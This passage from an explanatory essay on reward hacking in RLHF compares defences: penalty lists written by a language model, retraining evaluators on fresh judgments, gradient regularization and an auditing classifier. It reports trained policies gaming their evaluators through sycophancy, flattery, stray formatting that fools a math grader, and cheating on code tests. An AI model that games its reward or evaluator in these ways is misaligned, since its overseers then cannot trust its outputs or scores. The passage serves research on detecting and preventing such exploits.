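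The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose just as it had before, until a penalty covering such openings was added to the list. Dynalize therefore responds as late as a retrained discriminator does. Unlike a discriminator, it judges whether a behavior is a flaw, regardless of how common the behavior is in the reference data. This means it could act against flattery, which a shift penalty tolerates at the rate found in that data. In a version of the experiment with longer conversations, the model did write a penalty for unearned praise.

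The method may also catch changes that a discriminator misses, but only if the language model recognizes them as flaws. As with a discriminator, an exploit can persist if it raises the score by more than the penalty lowers it. The most common habits persisted at low rates to the end of the counseling run. The penalty was 0.5 in both tasks, but one evaluator's scores ended near 1 and the other's near 12, so the penalty may have been much weaker in the task with the higher scores.

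The language model's taste may also replace that of the people who trained the evaluator. One penalty discourages explaining why a suggested exercise works, and some psychologists may have liked such explanations for good reasons. Language models graded the benchmarks and no psychologist compared the final replies, so the results can't show whether this happened. The main grader was also the model that wrote the penalties, although two other models agreed that the counseling replies had improved.

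### What new human judgments add

Developers might use the exploits Dynalize finds to repair the evaluator. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new training pairs from their counseling run, each matching a response that triggered no penalty with one that triggered at least one penalty. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and retrained the evaluator. The benchmark score of a policy trained on the new evaluator again rose and then fell while the evaluator's score kept climbing. The exploits were mostly different from the earlier ones. The evaluator's accuracy on held-out comparisons had barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so developers could not use it to tell whether the repair had worked.

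But people did not label the new pairs. The preferred response in each pair had no penalties and a high score from the old evaluator, so any of the old evaluator's errors that the penalties didn't cover could carry over to the new one. Patching known exploits was not enough in this experiment, which didn't test what would happen if psychologists judged the policy's latest replies.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated that procedure in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a model with 7 billion parameters in place of a human labeler. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the labeler model chose the better answer to each. They then fitted a new evaluator, far smaller than the labeler model, and used it to train the policy.

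The evaluators became harder to exploit from round to round. For most versions of the procedure, gains in true value shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training each evaluator on the judgments from all rounds worked much better than using only those from the latest round. Restarting the policy from its original state each round also helped, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early exploits.

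The three-output example shows why fresh judgments help. In the reference data, where C makes up 1% of outputs, only 1.2% of random pairs compare A with C. After the policy moves to 50% A and 46% C, 46% of random pairs compare them. Labelers would prefer A in 95% of those comparisons, so the new evaluator would learn that C is bad, while a discriminator trained on the same outputs would learn only that C has become common.

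New judgments can correct an exploit even if a discriminator couldn't have detected it, and no matter how often it occurs in the reference data, but they can't correct errors that the labelers share, such as a taste for flattery. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the simulated labeler defines true value, so it can't make such errors. Results with real people may be less favorable. Judgments are also expensive and arrive in rounds, whereas a discriminator can train at any time without them.

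### Avoiding sharp peaks in the score

Another approach requires no reference data or second evaluator. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that exploits often occur at sharp peaks in the score, where a small change to the output changes the score a lot. For example, a judge might accept a wrong answer only because of its odd formatting.

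The gradient of the average score measures how quickly the score changes with each of the policy's parameters. Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction of the gradient to raise the score. *Gradient regularization* also subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective, which favors parameters where the score is high but changes fairly little when they change. To estimate this term, the program moves the parameters a small step along the gradient, computes the gradient again, and divides the difference between the two gradients by the step size. It reuses the same outputs, so this adds little time. In one experiment, the policy update went from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds.

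The argument that flat regions are more accurate assumes that true value changes smoothly. Suppose that when two outputs are close together, their true values differ by at most v, but that the evaluator's scores for a fraction P of the policy's pairs differ by more than K even though the outputs are close. With K larger than v, the evaluator's Bradley–Terry loss must then exceed the lowest possible loss by at least

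2 × (σ(K) − σ(v))² × P,

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With v = 1, K = 3 and P = 0.1, the excess is about 0.01. A flatter region has fewer such pairs and so removes this source of error. The proof that flat regions have fewer of them applies to continuous outputs with bell-curve noise, not to text, for which distance is hard to define.

The experiments use text, and one measures true value exactly. Language models worked on school math problems, and another language model with access to the correct answers graded their work. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without any protection learned to confuse the grader, and its real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. (Ackermann and colleagues observed stray brackets and made-up HTML tags in a smaller model's output.) Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization.

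In a test with general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model beat reference answers 44.2% of the time without protection, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the preferences for training the evaluator and judged the results, so answers that appealed to its biases would have counted as wins.

Gradient regularization might stop an exploit that a discriminator doesn't detect, if the exploit depends on precise details. It might also work where an exploit's gain in score outweighs a shift penalty. It is poorly suited to habits like flattery, because an evaluator may reward hundreds of flattering phrasings about equally, which makes the score flat across them. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favor flat regions where the score is wrong, though they did not observe this.

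The same limit appears in the three-output example. If the policy has one adjustable parameter for each type's share of outputs, the gradient for a type is its share times the difference between its score and the average score. When the policy produces only C, all three gradients are zero, so the method would not push it away from C. But the method relies on some outputs being close to others, and the example does not include any measure of closeness.

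### Evidence on subtler exploits

Repetitive chords and over-saturated pictures are about the easiest exploits for a discriminator to catch. The repetition is obvious within a single chord sequence, and a vision network can detect unusual color in a single picture. Catching these exploits is little evidence that a discriminator would catch a false claim in fluent prose, or agreement with a user who is wrong.

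Beigi and colleagues tested exploits of that second kind. They gave 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all scored highly by the evaluator, to their Auditor, a specialized classifier that reads the evaluator's internal features. The evaluator's average score was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, given only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor averaged 0.89 and 0.21. So a language model that reads outputs, as in Dynalize, can recognize many of these exploits, but GPT-4 separated them from genuine responses less sharply than the Auditor did.

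They also used the exploits they had found to retrain the evaluator, which allows a direct comparison. The figures are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Sycophancy | Cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| No protection | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 43.7% |
| Retrained evaluator | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Retraining the evaluator helped, but the Auditor helped more. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the Auditor checks responses continuously, while retraining is a one-time repair that the policy can eventually get around. However, they froze the Auditor for this stage, so neither it nor the retrained evaluator could adapt to the policy. The Auditor's advantage more likely comes from its narrower task or from how it lowers the reward. When a response looks like an exploit, the Auditor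 multiplies the evaluator's score by a number close to zero, so a higher score can do little to offset the penalty.

The Auditor's protection depends on which exploits it has trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy and tested on needlessly long answers, or the reverse, rated a genuine response above an exploit about three times in four. When one of the two tasks was coding, the rate fell to between 55% and 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Beigi and colleagues also note that flaws in the preference data itself may need other remedies.
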